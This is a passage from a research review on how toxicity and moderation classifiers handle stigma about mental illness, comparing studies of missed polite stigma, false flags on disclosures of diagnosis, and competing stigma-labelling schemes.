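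Two research assistants labelled the exchanges, working with a mental-health specialist. After dropping the uninformative ones, they had 4,141 snippets, each covering one question, and judged 1,909 (46%) stigmatizing. That is about three times the share in the random batch of news and Reddit passages. The share must be higher partly because the chatbot asked people outright whether they would fear, blame or avoid someone.

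Some of these answers sound supportive. One participant thought Avery's situation was partly the result of Avery's own actions, but also blamed a difficult background and insisted that mental issues are "never a personal weakness". The participant added that "you can prove you're strong by taking control of it". The annotators labelled the exchange as stigma about responsibility. The answer contains no rudeness for a classifier trained on rudeness to detect, and some readers would not call it stigmatizing.

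Meng and colleagues scored their corpus with Perspective and compared it with other collections of harmful language, including one of everyday microaggressions from Tumblr and one of tweets that other researchers had labelled as implicit hate. Both are known for veiled hostility, which should already be difficult for a toxicity classifier to detect. The stigmatizing answers about Avery scored even lower. The 158 answers labelled as refusing to help had scores indistinguishable from those of the non-stigmatizing answers.

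The result for refusals is more informative than the comparison between corpora. That comparison can't separate the effect of stigma from the effect of setting, because people paid to answer a courteous chatbot swear less than people on Twitter, whatever they think of Avery, so their harmless answers presumably score low too. When refusals score the same as harmless answers from the same interviews, the setting can't be the explanation. However, a refusal such as "No, I've got enough work of my own" is stigma only if depression is the reason, as with the remark about sharing an office with Sam.

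Meng and colleagues present the scores in charts and give no averages, AUC or share of answers above a threshold. They single out refusals as indistinguishable from harmless answers, so expressions of anger, for example, may have scored somewhat higher. Their corpus covers only one invented character with one diagnosis. It complements the news and Reddit collection, which contains hardly any stigma about depression, but nobody can calculate from it how much Perspective would have missed.

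### Stigma written to pass the filters

In *SDARE-BENCH*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used newer tools than Perspective and the open classifiers while building a test of how language models detect and respond to stigma. Their material consists of invented messages to an AI assistant and invented group chats among four people.

They built it in several steps:

1. They started from 1,997 everyday activities in an American survey of how people spend their time. Three language models rated these for plausibility, which left 188 settings for single messages and 127 for group chats.
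2. The models matched each setting with likely targets of stigma from a list of 93 conditions and circumstances.
3. Smaller language models drafted an outline for each item, specifying among other things the stereotype, the emotion and the discriminatory behaviour to include. Larger ones turned the outlines into messages and dialogues. They also wrote matched versions without stigma.
4. Five detectors screened the results, and the researchers discarded any item that even one of them flagged.

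The five detectors were OpenAI's moderation service; Detoxify; a hate-speech classifier trained on tweets; and two guardrail models, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian, which screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. Together they removed 46 single messages and 21 group chats. After further quality checks, 1,138 messages and 1,388 chats remained.

The five detectors together flagged at most 3.9% of the messages and 1.4% of the chats. These limits are based on totals of at least 1,187 messages and 1,526 chats before screening, calculated by adding the items lost at later checks back to the final counts. The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers also dropped the weaker of two competing versions of many items. But the totals include the stigma-free versions, so the detectors may have caught a somewhat larger share of the stigmatizing items alone.

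These results don't show that moderation tools miss 96% or more of stigma, because the test items were written to avoid overt abuse. Before generating the full set, Fong and colleagues worked with an anthropologist and a psychologist to refine the instructions until trial items contained no overt cues. The generating models then expressed stigma through indirect framing and unstated assumptions, so a filter for overt abuse would flag little of it. The researchers also discarded everything the five detectors caught, so every item in the finished collection passes all five.

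The screening shows that stigma can pass five detectors at once, including a service in current use, and that a language model can produce such text in quantity. It does not measure how often people write like that. The 93 targets also go well beyond mental illness, and the counts of removed items combine it with the others. ShieldGemma might also give quite different results if prompted with a description of stigma instead of abuse.

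### Ableist comments and the people they target

In the three tests so far, experts or language models decided what counted as stigma, and nobody asked people how toxic the texts were. In *How Toxicity Classifiers and Large Language Models Respond to Ableism*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) had both people and classifiers rate toxicity in roughly the same terms. They started with 100 social media comments and later expanded the set to 200, of which 175 are ableist. They classed 113 of these as implicit, such as patronising praise and intrusive questions, and 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats.

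The classifiers were Perspective, Microsoft's Azure service and OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers used the highest of each service's scores, which gave it the best chance of registering harm. On a ten-point scale, the classifiers gave the ableist comments an average of 2.46, and 130 disabled raters gave them 7.07. The 2.46 does not match the researchers' table of averages, which lists 3.34 for Perspective, 3.39 for Azure and 4.03 for OpenAI. Even with these higher numbers, the gap is at least three points.

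The gap in points is hard to interpret because the two scales are not strictly comparable. The raters judged severity, scoring how far a comment creates a hostile or negative environment from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely"). Perspective's score does not measure severity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. A comment that scores 0.25 is not a quarter as toxic as one that scores 1, and multiplying the score by ten does not turn it into a rating. The averages also don't show how many of the 175 comments would have crossed a given threshold, which is what a moderator would most want to know.

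The difference in scales can't easily explain the whole gap. If people used higher numbers than classifiers do, they should also have rated the 25 non-ableist comments higher. But the disabled raters' scores for those comments did not differ significantly from Perspective's or OpenAI's, and differed only modestly from Azure's. This evidence is not decisive, because the sample is small and both people and classifiers scored these comments near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to disagree.

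Context is another possible explanation. The survey introduced every comment by saying that a person with a disability was reading it on social media, while the classifiers received only the comment's text. For the comment "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?", disabled raters in the first version of the study gave an average score of 0.92 on a scale up to 1, while the classifiers averaged 0.03. The same question would be merely rude if it were addressed to someone filming a dance routine. So part of what the classifiers missed depended on information they never had. A website that runs a classifier on isolated comments has the same problem, so the missing context doesn't excuse the result, but it does mean better training alone might not fix it.

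The first version of the study, with 85 ableist comments, gives separate averages for implicit and explicit comments, on a scale up to 1.

| Source of the rating | Implicit (58 comments) | Explicit (27 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Perspective | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Azure | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| People without disabilities | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| People with disabilities | 0.64 | 0.79 |

People rated explicit comments only moderately higher than implicit ones, while the classifiers' averages roughly doubled and OpenAI's more than tripled. This would be expected if classifiers respond mainly to hostile wording and people respond to what a comment implies. Even for explicit comments, the classifiers' averages are well below the 0.7 threshold that researchers often apply to Perspective, so politeness explains only some of the shortfall. Ratings from people without disabilities were much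 closer to those from disabled people than to any classifier's scores, which suggests that people outside the targeted group can recognize most of what the classifiers miss.

Perspective's score for identity attacks should fit ableism well, but it averaged only 0.07 over the 100 comments, compared with 0.19 for toxicity.

It is hard to judge how much of this applies to mental illness, because the comments concern nine disabilities and Phutane and colleagues do not report how many are about psychiatric conditions. For the first version, they searched Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, blindness, deafness, dyslexia, stuttering, Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, among others, but they list none for depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Mental illness was better represented among the raters. Of the first 100 disabled raters, 60 reported a psychological disorder, a category in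 which the researchers include attention deficit. Some of the implicit comments would easily apply to mental illness. For example, people with depression are also told that they are seeking attention. But a request for a photograph "without the wheelchair" has no close equivalent.

### How close do the four tests come to a miss rate?

In all four studies, stigmatizing or ableist texts tended to get low scores, and where researchers compared them with harmless texts on the same subject, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. This was true of text that people wrote unprompted, answers to a chatbot and text written by language models. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because the studies share classifiers. Baes and colleagues and Fong and colleagues used the same hate-speech classifier and the same version of Detoxify, while Meng and colleagues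 and Phutane and colleagues both used Perspective.

Whether a lower threshold would help depends on the test. In the first version of the ableism study, the classifiers' average scores and the disabled raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, so they put the comments in a broadly similar order, although the classifiers' scores were much lower. A website could catch some of the missed comments by lowering its threshold. In the news and Reddit passages, where the AUC was 0.60, a lower threshold would mostly flag more harmless text. The difference is probably due to the material, since about a third of the ableist comments were openly hateful and some of the harmless ones were easy to recognize, such as an offer of closed captions. Toxicity scores seem to help less as the stigma becomes more polite and the harmless texts become grimmer discussions of illness.

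None of the four reports how often a current moderation service misses stigmatizing language in everyday text about mental illness, and the reason differs for each.

| Test | Everyday text? | About mental illness? | Current moderation service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baes and colleagues | Yes, but partly selected for difficulty | Yes, six conditions | No, older open models |
| Meng and colleagues | No, answers to a chatbot | Yes, depression only | Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026 |
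| Fong and colleagues | No, written by language models | In part | Yes, OpenAI's service among five detectors |
| Phutane and colleagues | Yes, but selected as examples of ableism | In part | Yes, but in earlier versions |

Filling the gap would mainly take annotation work rather than new methods. If about 15% of randomly chosen passages that mention a condition are stigmatizing, as in the first batch of news and Reddit texts, annotators would have to read about 1,300 passages to find 200 stigmatizing ones. Running a moderation service on those 200 at its usual threshold would estimate its miss rate to within about seven percentage points.

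## Do the classifiers wrongly flag people who mention mental illness?

Around 2020, Perspective gave fairly high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences only because they named a psychiatric condition. This is the opposite error to missing politely worded stigma, and it affects people who disclose a diagnosis or ask for help. How much the condition's name raised the score depended heavily on the sentence. There is less evidence about newer services, mainly because auditors usually count all disabilities together.

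### A few short sentences and a thousand longer ones

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, who worked at Google, put different descriptions of people into the same short sentences and scored the sentences with Perspective. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.)

| Description | "I am…" | "I will fight for…" |
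|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Tall | 0.03 | not given |
| No description | 0.08 | 0.14 |

None of these sentences is rude. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would have hidden both sentences about mental illness and none of the others. At the common threshold of 0.7, it would have hidden none of them.

For the main experiment, which used longer text, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases about disability, and measured how much the score changed. They had sorted the phrases into recommended and non-recommended using American guidelines on respectful language. For mental health, the recommended phrases included "a person with depression" and "a person with schizophrenia", and the others were "an insane person" and "an emotionally disturbed person".

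Recommended mental-health phrases raised the toxicity score by only 0.02 on average, while phrases that weren't recommended raised it by 0.07. Some of that larger increase may be fair, since many readers would find "an insane person" offensive. The recommended phrase for blindness raised scores by 0.04, more than the recommended mental-health phrases did.

The striking examples probably differ so much from the 0.02 average because they are short sentences with little besides the phrase, while longer sentences have other words that affect the score. The average also doesn't show how many sentences would have crossed a website's threshold. A disclosure such as "I have bipolar disorder, does anyone else here?" is closer to the short sentences than to a typical Reddit sentence about a third person, so the average may understate the risk to people who disclose their own mental illness.

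### Homelessness, guns and drugs

To find a cause, Hutchinson and colleagues examined 405,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset that raters had checked for mentions of disability. Raters marked 4,889 as mentioning mental illness. Of these, 1,030 (21%) were labelled toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. A classifier trained on these labels can reduce its errors by treating a phrase like "mentally ill" as a sign of toxicity, even though nearly four in five comments that mention mental illness were not labelled toxic.

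The researchers then asked which words tend to accompany mentions of mental illness. They built a sample with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, both among those that mentioned mental illness and among those that didn't, so that a word would not stand out merely because it was common in toxic comments. Names for the conditions stood out most. "Homeless" came next, and was more strongly associated with mental illness than "help" or "treatment". "Guns", "drugs", "police" and "addicts" were also over-represented.

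This is probably because the comments came from news sites, where people often discuss mental illness after a shooting or in an argument about homelessness. The training data therefore contain fewer ordinary conversations between patients.

Hutchinson and colleagues say these associations probably contribute to the high scores, but they did not test this by retraining a classifier on different comments. Perspective handled the word "gay" better after Jigsaw added harmless examples, which supports their explanation.

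### Clinical terms and everyday terms

Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, tested individual terms in ten sentence templates, such as "I have a … friend" and one about a neighbour with a butterfly garden. They compared two groups of disability terms with ordinary adjectives such as "tall":

- Clinical terms: depression, attention deficit disorder, autism spectrum disorder, hearing loss and visual impairment.
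- Everyday terms: autistic, mentally handicapped, physically handicapped, deaf and blind.

VADER, a sentiment tool that relies on a list of rated words and some rules, gave its most negative scores to depression and attention deficit disorder. A word list can't easily distinguish depression the illness from ordinary misery, because the same word is used for both. But a negative sentiment score doesn't mean a text is abusive, and a moderator would have no reason to remove a text for being sad.

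For toxicity, by contrast, Venkit and Wilson found that neither of two versions of Detoxify scored the clinical group significantly higher than the ordinary adjectives (p = .141 and .486). Both scored the everyday group significantly higher, with very high values for "autistic" and "mentally handicapped". Those two terms are poor stand-ins for mental illness, because autism is a developmental condition and "mentally handicapped" is a dated expression that usually refers to intellectual disability. The version trained on data from a Jigsaw competition about reducing unintended bias did no better than the other.

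Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, repeated the test with a control set of sentences that named no group. Clinical terms raised the toxicity scores by about 0.01, which was not significant, while everyday terms raised them by 0.06 in one version of Detoxify and 0.10 in the other. They conclude that all the models they tested are biased against disabled people. For the two toxicity models, the results clearly support this only for the everyday terms.

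The 2023 results are averages for each group of terms, so they don't show how depression scored by itself. Neither study tested schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or the phrase "mental illness", which produced the highest scores in 2020.

### Have newer services stopped doing this?

Several audits suggest that some classifiers have improved, but the services differ greatly. In the broadest audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries in 2024 to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. Google's moderation service wrongly flagged up to 99% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about disabled people and Jewish people. OpenAI's service was much better at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones. On a test set in which half the statements concerned disability, its AUC was 0.93, while Google's was 0.41, which is worse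 than guessing. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate speech against disabled people.

Their audit included a word-swapping test much like the one from 2020, but they found only 31 suitable sentences about disability, too few for a reliable result. The terms they swapped were "disabled", "handicapped" and two forms of "disability". They also estimated which words made harmless ToxiGen statements more likely to be flagged as hate speech. These included "disabled" and "mentally", though "mentally" could equally have come from "mentally ill" or "mentally disabled".

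Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services, including Llama Guard and a version of Anthropic's Claude prompted to act as a moderator. They divided the rate at which a service flagged harmless texts about a group by the rate at which it flagged harmless texts overall. A ratio above 1 means that the service wrongly flags texts about that group more often than average. Texts about disability scored above 1, and the services tended to flag them for reasons related to self-harm or health.

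This mechanism differs from the one in the 2020 study. Google's service returns a score for health as a topic, alongside its scores for insults and profanity. If a website hides any text with a high score in any category, its rule will wrongly hide a question about antidepressants that the service correctly scored as being about health.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found more reassuring results in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They wrote positive sentences about 125 groups, 13 of them defined by disability, and ran them through seven systems. Most systems gave these sentences an average hate score below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. But positive sentences are an easy test, because a person asking for support is more likely to write about fear, anger or self-harm, which a classifier could more easily mistake for abuse or danger.

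*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 258 counselling transcripts, which are closer to that kind of writing. OpenAI's service flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, so false alarms must have been rare. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine in ten of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category covering medical, legal and financial guidance, which counsellors routinely give.

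Kim and colleagues also measured how well the systems found harmful replies by therapists. Their figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 34% of the harmful replies and 33% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished between the two. These percentages are approximate, since they can't both be higher than the overall rate of 28%. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma avoided flagging so many harmless replies by flagging very little, and caught only 9% and 3% of the harmful ones.

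None of the four audits reports mental illness separately in its main results. The first two use a single disability category, Fasching and Lelkes mostly discuss other groups, and Kim and colleagues did not compare texts that name a diagnosis with texts that don't. The score of 0.62 is not evidence about a service running today, but nobody has shown that the problem has gone away for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

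### One cause for two errors

A classifier that relies on particular words can flag a harmless disclosure and pass a stigmatizing remark for the same reason. Consider these two sentences:

- "I am a person with mental illness."
- "I'd rather not live next door to him."

The first sentence names a condition and expresses no hostility. The second expresses social distance if the man's diagnosis is the reason for it, but it contains no word that a classifier could associate with abuse. A classifier that has learned to associate "mental illness" with toxic comments will score the first sentence as more toxic, although only the second is stigmatizing.

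Hartmann and colleagues found that, in the commercial services they audited, words that name a group often raised the hate-speech scores of harmless statements, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Such services could miss some stigma about mental illness, since people often express pity as praise, as in "It's so brave of you to try working."

They also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of false alarms, and hate expressed indirectly accounted for 19% to 28% of misses. Reliance on words therefore explains part of both problems, but the services made many other mistakes, such as flagging people who quoted hate speech to criticise it.

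Removing this reliance would reduce false alarms more than misses, because a classifier trained to detect rudeness could capture the full meaning of the second sentence and still not flag it.

### Moving the threshold

A website can't solve the problem by changing its threshold if the disclosure scores higher than the remark about the neighbour. Suppose the disclosure scores 0.62, as it did in 2020, and the remark scores 0.10, a number invented for illustration. Any threshold low enough to flag the remark would also flag the disclosure.

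| Threshold | The disclosure (0.62) | The remark about a neighbour (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Rightly passed | Missed |
| 0.50 | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
| 0.05 | Wrongly flagged | Caught |

No threshold classifies both sentences correctly, because the harmless disclosure of mental illness scores higher than the stigmatizing sentence. A high threshold flags neither sentence, a very low one flags both, and one between the two scores flags only the disclosure.

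In a large collection, a classifier will score some hateful statements above harmless ones and others below, so the choice of threshold still matters. Hartmann and colleagues found that on ToxiGen as a whole, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements and missed 75.4% of hateful ones, while Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. Perspective's AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements with a moderate number of extra false alarms. Google's AUC was 0.65, so changing its threshold could improve its results much less.

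Many websites leave this choice to the company that provides the classifier. OpenAI's and Mistral's services return a verdict along with their scores, and Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that the verdict changes at a score of about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. A website that uses these verdicts accepts the company's balance between the two errors, and the company probably did not consider disclosures of mental illness when choosing it.

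### Who bears the cost?

Hutchinson and colleagues describe three ways high scores for harmless text could hurt people. If a website removes high-scoring comments automatically, people with disabilities lose more of their comments than others do, because they write about disability more often. If moderators review comments before publication, the scores may determine whose comments wait longest. And if the website asks writers to reconsider a comment that "might be toxic", the request may imply to someone that naming their own illness is offensive.

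These cases are hypothetical, and the audits count errors on test collections, not posts that websites have hidden. The harm would depend on what a website does with flagged posts. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic removal, but a small website without paid moderators may have few other options.

Even a delay can defeat the purpose of a request for support. Someone who asks whether a new medication makes other people feel worse needs an answer that day, and may conclude that nobody cared to reply if the post is held for review. The delay also keeps the post from people who could have answered and from readers with the same diagnosis who were looking for others like themselves. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled people responded to wrongful removals by censoring themselves and withdrawing from platforms.

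A classifier can also make both errors in the same discussion. For example, a resident might comment on an article about supported housing that he has nothing against the tenants but would prefer them to live elsewhere. A tenant might reply, "I have schizophrenia and I've lived on this street for six years." If the classifier flags only the reply and the site hides it, other readers will see the resident's objection but not the tenant's answer.

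## What finer categories have been used instead of yes or no?

Four sets of labels published between 2024 and 2026 take their categories from theories of stigma. Whoever applies them judges whether a text is stigmatizing, instead of whether it is rude, and records the kind of stigma. If a classifier trained on such labels outperforms a toxicity classifier, the improvement could come from judging stigma instead of rudeness, from using finer categories, or from both.

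### From a questionnaire about Harry to seven labels

Corrigan's questionnaire about Harry is the Attribution Questionnaire, or AQ-27. *Does Mental Illness Stigma Differ Across Disorders?* (Dabas, 2021) describes it as 27 items in nine groups: blame, dangerousness, anger, fear, pity, helping, avoidance, coercion and segregation. Respondents answer each item on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much").

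Meng and colleagues reduced the nine to seven so that their chatbot would not ask nearly the same thing twice. They merged fear with dangerousness and coercion with segregation, then wrote one interview question for each of the seven. Two of the pairs look like this:

| Topic | AQ-27 item | Chatbot's question |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whether Harry's condition is his own fault | Whether Avery's situation is mainly a result of Avery's actions |
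| Pity | "How much sympathy and concern would you feel for Harry?" | Whether the participant would feel concern and sympathy for Avery |

The rewording matters in the first pair because someone can think that Avery's habits contributed to the depression without thinking that Avery is at fault. When people's first answers were short, the chatbot also asked whether the condition reflected personal weakness, which is closer to asking about fault.

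The annotators then chose one of seven stigma labels for each exchange, or marked it as non-stigmatizing.

| Label | What it covers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Believing that people control their illness and are responsible for it | 394 |
| Social distance | Staying away from them | 379 |
| Fear | Seeing them as dangerous, unpredictable or unsafe | 367 |
| Anger | Being irritated or annoyed with them | 298 |
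| Coercive segregation | Forcing them into an institution or treatment | 271 |
| Helping | Withholding support | 158 |
| Pity | Being unsympathetic | 42 |

If the usable answers were spread evenly over the seven questions, each question had about 590. If each label also came mostly from its own question, roughly two in three answers about responsibility were stigmatizing, compared with one in fourteen about sympathy. People were apparently much more willing to hold Avery responsible than to admit they didn't care.

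Giving each exchange one label suits an interview where each exchange covers one question, but people don't always keep to the question. A participant who would refuse to rent to Avery for fear of an outburst expresses both social distance and fear, but the annotators could record only one.

Merging the groups also lost information. In the attribution model, dangerousness is a belief that leads to fear, which is an emotion. Once the two share a label, nobody can use the labels to check whether people who hold the belief also feel the emotion. Merging coercion with segregation hides a similar difference, because a person might want Avery to be forced to take medication but to stay at home.

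Unlike AQ-27, the seven labels also don't record how strongly someone agrees. A participant who would have given fear a 4 on the questionnaire and one who would have given it a 9 could get the same label. The labels still give more detail than a yes or no, because they identify the kind of stigma.

### A taxonomy with five levels

Baes and colleagues begin with the yes-or-no question and go further only when the answer is yes. Their taxonomy has these levels:

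1. Presence: whether the text contains stigma at all.
2. Mode: expressed or enacted, perceived or experienced, or both.
3. Domain: public stigma, self-stigma, structural stigma, or associative stigma, which falls on relatives, carers and others close to the person.
4. Part of public stigma: beliefs, emotions or behaviour.
5. Component: the particular belief, emotion or behaviour.

From the third level down, annotators could choose several labels for the same passage. Of the 87 stigmatizing passages, 62 contain public stigma, 24 self-stigma, six structural stigma and one associative stigma. The last two levels apply only to public stigma. The table shows its components and the number of passages with each.

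| Part | Components |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Moral or character flaw (14), incompetence (14), lack of control (11), trivialization (9), pity or condescension (8), dangerousness (7), no prospect of recovery (5), support for segregation (4), control over the illness (3), blame (2), contamination (1), coercion (0) |
| Emotions | Anger (4), disgust (4), fear (2), pity (0), ambivalence (0) |
| Behaviour | Bullying or mocking (4), social distancing (1) |

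Baes and colleagues took the modes from a framework for mental-illness stigma published in 2018 and the domains from a 2022 commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. They adapted most of the components from five questionnaires, including AQ-27, and wrote their own definitions of disgust, ambivalence and mocking.

The taxonomy includes two contradictory beliefs about control. Someone who thinks a depressed man could "snap out of it" believes the man can control his illness, while someone who calls him unpredictable believes he can't. According to the attribution model, people should be kinder when they see an illness as uncontrollable, but Baes and colleagues count this view as stigma when it becomes a belief that the person can't control their behaviour.

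None of the seven interview labels clearly covers incompetence or trivialization, two of the most common beliefs in this table. Blame, the most common label in the interviews, appears in only two passages here. Much of this difference probably arises because the chatbot asked everyone about responsibility, whereas journalists and Reddit users chose their own subjects. A label set designed around interview questions may therefore leave out stigma that people express unprompted.

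Behaviour also looks rarer in the table than it might under another scheme. Baes and colleagues classify support for segregation or coercion as a belief, because the writer thinks it should happen. Corrigan's model classifies both as discrimination, which it counts as behaviour. Comparing the shares of belief and behaviour across schemes therefore requires checking where each one puts such statements.

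### Displaying stigma or discussing it

The annotators needed decision rules mainly for the first two levels. Under the rule for presence, a text contains stigma if it directs at least one of the following at people with a mental health condition, or at those associated with them:

- a negative trait, such as being weak or unpredictable
- a negative emotional reaction, such as contempt
- negative treatment, including discriminatory laws and institutional practices
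- demeaning language
- a stigmatizing use of the name of a condition, for instance as a metaphor.

There were three exceptions. The annotators answered no if the negativity had nothing to do with mental health, if it concerned a particular situation and implied no general attitude, or if the text discussed or criticized stigma without displaying it.

The last exception is the most important and the hardest to apply. In one of the model examples that Baes and colleagues wrote, a person says that a landlord rejected their application after learning of their mental illness. They count it as stigma because it describes discriminatory treatment. If the same person had instead written, "Landlords should stop judging people like me," the sentence would criticize stigma without showing any, and the answer would be no.

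Baes and colleagues don't consistently distinguish reporting a negative attitude from sharing it. Annotators should answer no when a journalist writes about negative attitudes to schizophrenia without sharing them. But one of the taxonomy's examples for emotions is "Many feel uneasy around people who are mentally ill," which a journalist could write to introduce an article against stigma.

As the landlord example shows, "stigma present" can't mean that the writer did something wrong. The second level, mode, is supposed to separate such cases, and the rejected tenant's account belongs under perceived or experienced stigma. But the expressed or enacted mode covers both writers who express stigma themselves and writers who describe a person or institution enacting it. A reporter who writes that police used force on a man after noting his psychiatric history gets the same mode as someone who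 thinks the police were right.

Annotators are supposed to choose both modes for self-stigma, because someone who writes "I'm a burden because of my illness" is both the target of the stereotype and the person repeating it. At least one passage breaks this rule, since the published totals show 24 passages with self-stigma and only 23 with both modes. The totals also suggest that most passages with both modes contain self-stigma, rather than, say, a patient complaining of rejection and then insulting other patients.

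The interview chatbot asked whether participants would feel anger at Avery for actions such as yelling at someone. A person who said yes might be angry with anybody who yelled. Baes and colleagues make an exception for particular situations, so they would probably not count that answer as stigma, and some of the 298 answers labelled "anger" might be harmless under their rules.

### One post with three labels

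The Reddit post about the woman with a history of alcohol problems shows how the levels work together. The writer explicitly links wanting to keep her away to that history, so stigma is present. If the writer had objected only that she once stole from the family, the first exception would have applied. The writer is expressing the stigma, and it is public stigma because it is about someone else.

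Its three labels cover all three parts of public stigma. Social distancing is behaviour, fear is an emotion, and the moral or character flaw is a belief. The annotators could also have argued for dangerousness, since the writer expects her to try to hurt the family.

These are the three steps of the attribution model, in reverse order. The labels show that a belief, an emotion and a wish for distance occur together, but not that one caused another. The post is the only one of the 470 passages with the social distancing label, so a scheme that allowed one label per text might have left the collection with no example of it.

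### Stigma from the side of the person who suffers it

Research on drugs and alcohol has produced a different set of labels. Roesler, Johnny and colleagues (2024), in *A theory-informed deep learning approach to extracting and characterizing substance use-related stigma*, labelled 2,214 Reddit posts about alcohol, cannabis and opioids. They used three categories from the Stigma Framework, a theory that describes how people who suffer stigma experience it. Wang, Pike and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Stigma Phenotypes in Social Media Narratives of Substance Use*, explain the categories with everyday examples:

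- Enacted stigma is stereotyping or discrimination that has happened, such as being called a drug addict.
- Anticipated stigma is the expectation of it, which might lead someone to hide liquor bottles from relatives.
- Internalized stigma is another name for self-stigma, such as feeling worthless because of one's drug use.

Anticipated and enacted stigma differ partly in timing. "My family will disown me if I tell them" is anticipated stigma, and it becomes enacted stigma only if the family disowns the person. Motive also matters. If a man's partner leaves because he has become apathetic, Roesler and colleagues don't count the break-up as stigma, even if drugs caused the apathy.

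A post could have any combination of the three labels, and Roesler and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each. A post in their data might express contempt for other drug users and also describe how the writer hides their own use and feels guilty about it.

Anticipated stigma is the most useful addition. In the example of the hidden bottles, nobody has yet said or done anything stigmatizing, but the fear of judgement already affects how the person lives. Baes and colleagues have a mode for perceived or experienced stigma, which might include such a post but doesn't separate what happened from what someone expects.

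Enacted stigma is a less clear-cut category. The framework defines it as something a person experiences, but Roesler and colleagues also found writers enacting it, for example by calling a sister "a hopeless alcoholic". If the sister complained about the insult, her complaint would be enacted stigma too, so the category does not separate an attack from a report of one.

Questionnaires based on the same framework can be more specific about where stigma happens. *The Unique Experience of Intersectional Stigma and Racism*, a study of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who inject drugs, used a questionnaire with separate questions about families and healthcare. For each setting, the questionnaire has three items on enacted stigma and three on anticipated stigma. It also has six items on internalized stigma.

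### Ninety-three stigmas and a cast of speakers

In SDARE-Bench, Fong and colleagues give each stigmatizing item a stigma type from their list of 93 conditions and circumstances, which identifies what people look down on. Other labels describe how people do it:

- Four sources: public, self, structural and associational stigma.
- Five stereotypes: dangerousness, unpredictability, incompetence, blame and character weakness.
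- Six forms of prejudice: fear, disgust, anger, contempt, discomfort and patronising pity.
- Four forms of discrimination: withholding help, avoidance, coercive treatment and segregation.

An item can have at most one stereotype, one form of prejudice and one form of discrimination, and it must have at least one of the three. It can therefore combine a belief, an emotion and a behaviour, but not two beliefs.

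Fong and colleagues also gave each speaker a role adapted from research on bullying. The stigmatiser judges the target, a reinforcer supports the stigmatiser, a defender objects, and a bystander neither supports nor objects. In some items the target is also the stigmatiser, which represents self-stigma.

Fong and colleagues chose most of these labels at random before the language models wrote the text, so the proportions of blame and fear in SDARE-Bench can't be used to estimate how common either is. But this method also lets the benchmark include many examples of a category that rarely appeared in the news and Reddit passages.

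The next table applies all four schemes to the post about the woman with alcohol problems. Only the labels from Baes and colleagues are real, and the rest are plausible readings of the other schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Several labels at once? | Labels for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | No | Social distance or fear |
| Baes and colleagues | Yes | Social distancing, fear, and moral or character flaw |
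| Roesler and colleagues | Yes | Enacted stigma |
| Fong and colleagues | One of each kind | Character weakness or dangerousness, fear, and avoidance |

### Are pity and help really stigma?

The interview labels "helping" and "pity" seem oddly named for kinds of stigma, since most people who are ill would like some of both. Meng and colleagues kept the names of the AQ-27 topics but applied them to the unfavourable answers. A participant who felt sorry for Avery and offered to take over a work project would count as non-stigmatizing on both.

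That solves one problem, but it misses sympathy and help that are stigmatizing. One example is the remark about Sam, "Bless him, we can't expect him to make his own decisions." The speaker isn't unsympathetic or refusing to help, so neither label fits. Meng and colleagues noticed similar attitudes in their interviews, where some participants proposed to "teach" people with mental illness how to live or told them what they "definitely need".

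Baes and colleagues try to deal with this by listing pity twice, once as a belief and once as an emotion. The belief, which they call pity or condescension, is that someone is helpless, childlike or inferior. They found it in eight passages, and found no examples of the emotion. They define the emotion in one place as "compassionate but patronising" and elsewhere as an expression of pity, sorrow or sympathy, which would include ordinary kindness. Their example of the belief, "I would feel sympathy for Harry," is also poor. Meng and colleagues would treat an answer like that as a sign that stigma is absent.

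Fong and colleagues give the clearest definition of patronising pity: it is condescending and reduces the target "to someone helpless or lesser". The remark about Sam fits this definition, and could also get their labels for incompetence and coercive treatment, which includes overriding someone's autonomy. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" would get none of these labels.

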